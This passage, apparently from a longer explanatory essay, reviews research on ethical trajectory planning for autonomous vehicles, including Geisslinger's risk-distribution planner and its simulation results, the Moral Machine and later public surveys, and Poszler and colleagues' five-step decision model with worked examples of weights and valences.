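Geisslinger describes this danger in his dissertation and divides the discount by the number of road users as well. The weight is then (1 − r)/n, which is always positive.

The equality cost can still defeat the aim. Suppose one person has a risk of 0.1, another has none, and all weights are 1. The Bayes cost is 0.05 and the equality cost is 0.1, for a total of 0.15. If the planner raises the second person's risk to 0.1 as well, the Bayes cost rises to 0.1 and the equality cost falls to zero. The total falls to 0.1, although one person is worse off and nobody is better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. With the weights that Geisslinger later took from a survey, it happens only if the safer person has a responsibility share above about 0.55. It is probably rare in traffic, because a vehicle that moves closer to someone usually increases its own risk too.

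The responsibility principle was also supposed to help protect a person on the pavement who could die to save five people who ignored a red light. Geisslinger interprets the German ethics code's protection of uninvolved people in terms of responsibility, but he does not specify how large each person's share is. If the other principles are tied as before, his corrected formula counts hitting the one person as 1 and hitting the five as 5 × (1 − r), where r is the share of responsibility each of the five bears. The person on the pavement survives only if that share is above 0.8, so a moderate discount for rule-breakers would not resolve the conflict with rule 9.

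### What happened in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their "ethical" planner in 2,000 traffic scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection for testing driving software. They compared it with a selfish planner, which minimises only the vehicle's own risk, and a standard planner, which doesn't consider risk. The ethical planner gave all its principles equal weight.

Most of the risks were close to zero, so the researchers compared the 100 highest for each group of road users. The vehicle's own risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, while the risks to others, especially vulnerable road users, were significantly lower under the ethical one. The simulated accidents supported this less clearly, as the accumulated harm to all other road users was similar under the two planners. The researchers attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small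 number of accidents.

The dissertation repeats the comparison with survey weights of 0.53 for Bayes, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. It also tests each principle separately. The table gives the total harm from all simulated accidents. The figures for other road users include those for vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Vehicle itself | Other road users | Vulnerable road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
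| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Ethical | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Here vulnerable road users suffer less than half as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Harm to them fell by 1.91, while harm to the autonomous vehicle's occupants rose by 0.51 and harm to the remaining road users, essentially people in other vehicles, rose from 3.16 to 4.23. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the vehicle, but about twice as much of the extra harm went to the remaining road users as to the vehicle's occupants.

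Most of the improvement over the standard planner comes from considering risk at all. Even the selfish planner cut the harm to other road users by 60%, presumably because a vehicle that avoids a collision to protect itself also protects the other party.

In these scenarios, adding equality and maximin to the Bayes principle at the survey weights made very little difference. Minimising total risk alone, as the Bayes principle does, did almost as well for vulnerable road users as the full combination (1.58 against 1.50 in the table) and slightly better for everyone else. Maximin alone was nearly as bad as ignoring risk.

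All these differences come from a few accidents. Harm to one person is at most 1, so two severe collisions could account for the whole gap between 3.41 and 1.50. The scenarios also don't represent typical traffic. Many are deliberately critical, and the winning planners in the two phases of a 2023 competition solved only 36% and 50% of the scenarios they faced.

A more serious limitation is that the other road users follow fixed paths and do not react to the autonomous vehicle. A car behind may slowly drive into it, which a real driver would hardly ever do. Because only the autonomous vehicle can act to avoid a collision, the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the tests. The mistake in the preprint's formula therefore did not affect the results, but the most controversial of the five principles remains untested.

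Geisslinger then added the maximum acceptable risk to the ethical planner. With a threshold of one in 100,000, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, a far bigger change than the difference of 0.33 between the selfish and ethical planners. The distribution of harm between the groups hardly changed. With a stricter threshold of one in a million, total harm was higher, at 12.73. He suspects that this is because the movements of the other traffic are fixed, and driving slowly or stopping does not help when nobody else brakes.

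The code is public, so other researchers can check these results. Running all the scenarios takes about 48 hours with a graphics processor and ten parallel processes, according to TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, the online repository of TUM's automotive engineers.

### Philosophical and technical criticism

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded to the paper in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to another group of critics, they object that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can directly conflict.

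The first objection seems fair for maximin. Rawls used it to choose the basic institutions of a society, which is very different from comparing possible injuries over the next two seconds. The second is true, but less damaging. Geisslinger found scenarios in which the trajectories preferred by different principles were more than 15 metres apart after two seconds. A weighted sum is meant to settle such conflicts, so the question is whether anyone can justify the weights. Geisslinger offers a general defence in his dissertation that would apply here. He writes that philosophers look for consistent and final solutions, whereas engineers try to improve on what exists. That is a good reason to build the planner, but it doesn't show that any particular set of weights is fair.

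Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), who summarise that comment, raise their own objection in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, arguing that risk can look different to each road user. When an autonomous vehicle overtakes through another driver's blind spot, it may have determined that the manoeuvre is safe while the other driver is unaware of it. Their planner can minimise risk from the vehicle's perspective, from that of the other road users, or from both together.

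The researchers simulated 683 CommonRoad scenarios with turns, merging and motorway driving. Compared with the version that considered only the vehicle's perspective, the combined version reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and increased the vehicle's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. The ranges reflect three levels of uncertainty about the autonomous vehicle, which they assigned to the other road users by hand. The version that considered only the other road users' perspective gave the worst overall result because it put the vehicle in so much danger.

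The Munich planner accounts for differences between the parties in the severity of a collision, although Tolksdorf and colleagues claim that it ignores differences in both severity and uncertainty. In the collision between the car and the cyclist, the harm model starts from a change in speed of 8.4 m/s for one party and 0.5 m/s for the other, then applies a different curve to each. Geisslinger also keeps a separate risk value for each party in every possible collision.

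They are right that the Munich planner predicts what a cyclist will do but doesn't account for the cyclist's uncertainty about what the vehicle will do. This matters on real roads, where a surprised cyclist may swerve. But their own simulation can't show how much, because its traffic doesn't react either, so a driver who fails to see the vehicle behaves exactly like one who sees it clearly. The reductions of 8.4% to 22.3% are therefore in calculated risk, which partly measures what other people could know, and they may not mean fewer injuries.

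### From simulation to the road

In February 2023, TUM announced in *Autonomous driving* (2023) that it would test the software on the road with EDGAR, a Volkswagen van that its engineers have fitted with sensors and computers and that carries a safety driver. When TUM accepted Geisslinger's dissertation in April 2024, the planner had not yet run on a real vehicle, and the dissertation lists the work with EDGAR as a future task.

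Speed was one obstacle. In the announcement, Geisslinger said the algorithm chooses among thousands of possible behaviours in a fraction of a second. But his dissertation reports that the prototype takes about 2.7 milliseconds per trajectory on a single core of a laptop processor, so 1,000 trajectories would take almost three seconds. Predicting other road users' movements and calculating the areas they could legally reach takes another 107 milliseconds, already more than the 100 milliseconds available for each plan. Faster code and parallel processing should help a great deal, since the software can assess each trajectory independently.

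Commercial fleets have the road experience that the Munich planner lacks. According to Waymo's own analyses of its driverless miles, its cars have substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers. This is much stronger evidence about safety than any simulation, and it is directly relevant to the German code's demand for a positive balance of risks. But it reveals little about how a planner distributes risk. In Geisslinger's table, the selfish and ethical planners differ by only 2% in total harm, yet vulnerable road users suffer more than twice as much harm under the selfish one. Even separate crash figures for pedestrians and cyclists would show only how safe they are around driverless cars compared with human drivers. Finding out whether a different planner would have protected them better, and how much risk it would have added for passengers, would require running both planners in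 the same situations.

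## Surveys of the public and reviews of ethical requirements

The Munich planner needs weights for its principles and a threshold for acceptable risk, and its designers hoped that surveys of people's moral intuitions would help to set them. A survey's usefulness for this depends on its questions. In the best-known survey, the Moral Machine experiment, participants chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash, a situation the planner hardly ever encounters.

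### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 researchers launched an online game called the Moral Machine. It shows an autonomous vehicle that is bound to kill someone, and the player decides whether it stays on course or swerves. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. More than 2.3 million people took part, according to the accepted manuscript.

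Players saw 13 dilemmas per session. The dilemmas varied nine factors: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the vehicle had to swerve. Since several factors changed at once, the researchers used conjoint analysis, which estimates how much each factor changes a character's chance of being spared, averaged over all the others. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

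The other two strong preferences were for humans over animals and for more lives over fewer. Players also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, but less strongly. The players' own age, gender, education, income, politics and religion made little difference, and none reversed a preference.

Preferences differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The "Southern" cluster, made up of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence, had a stronger one. Players there also strongly favoured women and had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. Players from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. The Munich responsibility principle,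 which gives less weight to the risk of people who break traffic rules, would therefore probably be easier to defend in Germany than in a country where crossing on red is common.

Awad and colleagues compared their results with the German ethics code. Rule 9 leaves open whether software may reduce the number of victims, and they found strong public support for doing so. But the rule also prohibits distinctions by age, which conflicts with the public's wish to save children. Awad and colleagues think governments need not follow the majority but should be ready to explain themselves when a vehicle kills a child to save an adult.

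The experiment offers very little help in setting weights. A preference for saving more lives is a reason to give the Bayes principle some weight, but in the trolley case any weight above zero favors the same choice. The game made every death certain and assumed that the vehicle could always identify children and doctors. The researchers admit that these assumptions are technologically unrealistic and that their self-selected players may not represent their countries.

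### Equal treatment as a third option

In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that the game could not detect a wish for equality because it never offered equality as an answer. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. One group had to choose whom to save, and 87.7% chose women over men. The other group could also choose to treat both equally, and 97.9% did.

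The Moral Machine team responded in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020). They objected that the first two options contained the word "kill" and the third did not, which made equal treatment sound harmless. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted vehicles to ignore gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%). However, the Moral Machine team noted that on half the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

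They also had their own unpublished data from 585,531 users, who had set a slider for each of the nine factors after playing. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common choice for gender and fitness but not for age, where users still favoured the young. The slider settings clearly contradicted choices in the game only on social status, since users who had spared executives over homeless people said that status should not count.

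This is decent evidence, but each slider started near the position that the user's earlier answers implied, which probably made people look more consistent than they are. The two sides are closer than their exchange suggests, since neither has good evidence that people want vehicles to act on gender, fitness or status. They still disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equal treatment regardless of age.

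Two other results matter more for the Munich planner, which does not use age. According to Awad and colleagues, equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question in Bigman and Gray's first study except the one about the number of victims. That would support Paulo and Kirchmair's claim that most people want to protect the larger group. Hölzer had questioned this claim because of the figures in a survey with the same kind of third option. In the second study, 53.1% wanted vehicles to spare people who obey the law over people who break it, so the public seems to be almost evenly divided on the most controversial of the Munich principles.

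### Preferences that the law would not accept

Even an accurate survey could find public preferences that should not be programmed into vehicles. Colin Gavaghan, a law professor at the University of Otago, made this point in Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2018), a collection of comments on the Moral Machine. He thought that favouring people by sex or income would be hard to reconcile with discrimination law. He also asked at what age a child's life would start to count for less. In *Applying ethical theories to the decision-making of self-driving vehicles*, Poszler, Geisslinger and colleagues (2023) found the same objection to programming such preferences in several earlier publications, some of which argue that choosing victims by age would violate human dignity.

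Lütge co-authored that review, but it collects other people's arguments, which are not necessarily his own. Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge (2024) give their own views in a later paper, *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles*. They note that Moral Machine players preferred to sacrifice people who were old, overweight or homeless. They warn against adopting such preferences blindly, because that risks the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of inferring what is right from what people think.

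They add that the European Commission prohibits discrimination by personal characteristics, but the document they cite, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), is a set of non-binding expert recommendations. The binding bans are in the German Act and the EU regulation of 2022.

This criticism is fairly mild, and they still want public preferences to break ties between ethical theories and help set numbers, as long as the result stays within the law. That seems the right role for surveys, though they would have to ask about risk instead of certain death.

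### A survey about lane position

Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked such a question. (Lütge examined Krügel's dissertation but did not run this survey.) They showed a representative sample of Germans a picture of an autonomous vehicle driving between two other road users. Respondents could move the vehicle left or right in 99 small steps. The overall chance of a crash was very low, but it rose as the vehicle moved from the middle toward either side. Any collision would kill everyone involved.

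Each respondent saw one of 29 situations, which differed in how many people sat in the other cars, whether a cyclist replaced the car on the right, and whether the respondent was asked to imagine sitting in the autonomous vehicle. Of 4,104 people, only the 1,807 who answered two control questions correctly completed the survey. This excluded more than half of a representative sample, and the people who understood the task may have differed from those who did not.

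On average, respondents moved the vehicle away from the car with more people in it, although this made a crash more likely overall. They moved it further as the difference in occupants grew. In Krügel and Uhl's regression, going from one person in each car to five in one and one in the other shifted an empty vehicle by about nine of the 99 steps.

The shift was almost as large, about eight steps, when respondents imagined themselves on board. They accepted a higher risk of their own death to lower the risk to a larger group. To rule out a misunderstanding, the researchers invited some respondents back and asked 51 of them where a passenger's risk of an accident would be lowest. On average, they placed the vehicle almost exactly in the middle.

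In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found that people approve of utilitarian vehicles, which sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of people, and would like others to buy them. But the same people would prefer to have a vehicle that protects its passengers no matter what. If buyers act on that preference, manufacturers have little reason to sell utilitarian vehicles.

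Krügel and Uhl think the dilemma may be less serious when the sacrifice is a risk rather than a certain death. They compare it to rescuing a child from a burning building, which people are more willing to do if they might survive. This is plausible, but the two studies asked different questions. Survey participants gave up nothing by choosing where a vehicle should drive in a picture, and someone who moved it eight steps to the right may still buy the model that stays in the middle. The survey is useful for regulators because it shows that people find this kind of driving acceptable, but it provides much less evidence about what they would pay for.

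The study also comes closer than the Moral Machine to the Munich planner's task, but the planner's weights cannot be derived from its results. Krügel and Uhl do not report which position would have led to the fewest expected deaths, so it is unclear whether respondents gave the larger group as much extra room as the Bayes principle requires. Because every collision was fatal, the worst possible harm was the same in every position, so the answers provide no evidence about the maximin principle.

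Krügel and Uhl suggest that an algorithm trained on the judgments of a representative sample could help build consensus. The AI researcher Toby Walsh had already objected to this sort of idea in the comments Scimex collected, saying that the values of machines should not be "some blurred average" of a country. He has a point, because few respondents may have chosen the average position. A consensus would require people to accept the result after hearing the reasons for it.

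### What the literature review found

Survey respondents can only choose between principles that someone has already proposed. Poszler and colleagues collected these proposals in a 2023 review, which also forms part of Poszler's 2024 dissertation, *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems*, which Lütge supervised. They searched four databases for work published up to July 2023, then checked the works that these publications cited and the works that cited them. They kept 101 journal articles, book chapters and conference papers in English that apply ethical theories to the decisions of autonomous vehicles.

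The review excluded publications that only discuss whether vehicles should make ethical decisions at all. That is reasonable for a review meant to help engineers, but it means the review is not evidence that programming ethics into vehicles is a good idea.

The team sorted the arguments for and against each theory into social, moral or legal, and functional ones. An ethics of risk does well on realism, but the review also reports objections to it that the Munich papers discuss less. A vehicle that only minimised risk would often stop. Collecting enough data to estimate everyone's risk could invade people's privacy. And since crash severity rises with vehicle mass, a planner that reduces total harm may crash more often with small, cheap cars, which would favour people who can afford bigger ones.

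The review found serious drawbacks in every theory, and many of the publications recommend combining several. It lists the Munich formula, which is one such combination, among the solutions. The reviewers were therefore partly assessing their own work, though they record the objections.

For her dissertation, Poszler also interviewed experts in philosophy, AI and cognitive science, and published the study with Portmann and Lütge. Of these experts, 83% mentioned that programmers can capture ethics only in part, and 92% recommended involving many stakeholders in deciding which principles to use. This recommendation does not settle who decides when the stakeholders disagree.

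### A decision in five steps

The 2024 paper turns these requirements into a procedure for dangerous situations. Poszler and colleagues drew on twelve technical standards, fourteen laws and policy documents, and academic work, starting with ten publications from the review that describe detailed decision processes. They took the demand for "shared ethical principles" in distributing risk from the Commission's 2020 recommendations. For the priority of human life over property, they cite AI4People's ethical guidelines for the automotive sector, which Lütge and six co-authors published in 2021.

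In the paper's example, an autonomous vehicle can hit an oncoming vehicle, the vehicle in front, a pedestrian on the pavement or a wall. The table gives each party's risk and the final cost of each path.

| Path | Own passengers | Oncoming vehicle | Vehicle in front | Pedestrian | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming vehicle | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Vehicle in front | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.49 |
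| Pedestrian | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | excluded |
| Wall | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.58 |

The vehicle goes through five steps:

1. It works out the possible paths and calculates each person's risk on each of them.
2. It checks whether it can fulfil its duties not to endanger its passengers or anyone else. Here a duty fails if someone's risk exceeds 0.2, which happens on all four paths, so the vehicle switches to "hazard" mode and ignores comfort and travel time.
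3. It excludes prohibited paths. If the probability of a collision is above 0.8, the harm must not exceed 0.7, and if the harm is above 0.8, the probability must not exceed 0.6. The path towards the pedestrian fails the second test, with a harm of 0.9 and a probability of 0.8.
4. It multiplies each remaining risk by a "valence", a factor for the vulnerability of the road user. Pedestrians have a valence of 1.0, cyclists 0.8 and people in motor vehicles 0.5.
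5. It adds up the total risk and the differences in risk between people, each with a weight of 0.5, and takes the path with the lowest result. The vehicle hits the oncoming vehicle.

The third step improves on the 2021 formula, in which the maximin principle was a cost that ignored probability. Severe harm now rules out a path only if it is also fairly likely. But the two tests can accept a path with a higher risk than one they reject. A path with a probability of 0.8 and a harm of 0.8 passes both, at a risk of 0.64, while a path with a probability of 0.61 and a harm of 0.81 fails, at a risk of 0.49. An earlier conference version, Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge's *A five-step ethical decision-making model for self-driving vehicles*, also limited overall risk at this step, which could have ruled out the first path, but the 2024 version drops that limit.

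The 2022 planner could give less weight to an individual who broke a traffic rule. The five-step model instead assigns responsibility by type of road user, because motor vehicles bring more danger into traffic. A pedestrian who crosses on red therefore keeps the full valence of 1.0, and the software does not have to judge people's conduct in a fraction of a second. But a child in the back seat of a car counts half as much as an adult on foot, although the child created no danger.

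### The terms that still need numbers

The authors stress that all these figures are only illustrations and that real risks would have to be far smaller. They list the terms that somebody still has to define:

- the duties in the second step and the risk at which they fail
- the limits on collision probability and harm
- the types of road user and their valences
- the principles for distributing risk and their weights

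For some of these, they suggest starting points, such as the time left before a collision or the dose limits used in radiation protection. They also cite a survey by Meder and colleagues that comes close to asking the public for a threshold directly. *How should autonomous cars drive?* (2019) asked people how likely a collision with a pedestrian would have to be before a vehicle may leave its lane.

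Valence shows how much a definition can matter. The paper defines it as a weight for relative vulnerability but gives no technical measure for it. An autonomous vehicle might have to move towards either a car, whose driver would then have a risk of 0.10, or a motorcyclist, who would have a risk of 0.08. For simplicity, this example leaves out the vehicle's own risk, so the final cost of each path equals the adjusted risk of the one person in danger.

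If valence depends on the type of vehicle, as in the example, a motorcycle is a motor vehicle and both people get 0.5. The costs are 0.05 for the driver and 0.04 for the motorcyclist, so the autonomous vehicle moves towards the motorcyclist. If valence depends on whether a person has a protective body around them, the motorcyclist should get 0.8, the same as a cyclist. His cost then rises to 0.064, and the autonomous vehicle moves towards the car. Both definitions are reasonable readings of "vulnerability", and an engineer could adopt one without realising there was an alternative.

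With a valence of 1.0 for pedestrians and 0.5 for car occupants, an occupant's risk has to be twice a pedestrian's to count equally in the model. The harm estimate should already reflect that pedestrians are easier to injure, so valence protects them a second time, as the authors acknowledge.

Krügel and Uhl's survey happens to test whether the public wants this second protection. Every collision in it killed everyone involved, so a cyclist was no more fragile than a driver, and any extra room that respondents gave the cyclist was valence in the model's sense. With one person on each side, they gave the cyclist only slightly more room than the car, a difference that was not statistically significant at the 5% level. When the car on the other side held four or five people, respondents kept the vehicle significantly further from a lone cyclist than from a lone driver. People seem to want some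 additional protection for cyclists, but these answers give little support to a factor as large as 0.8 against 0.5.
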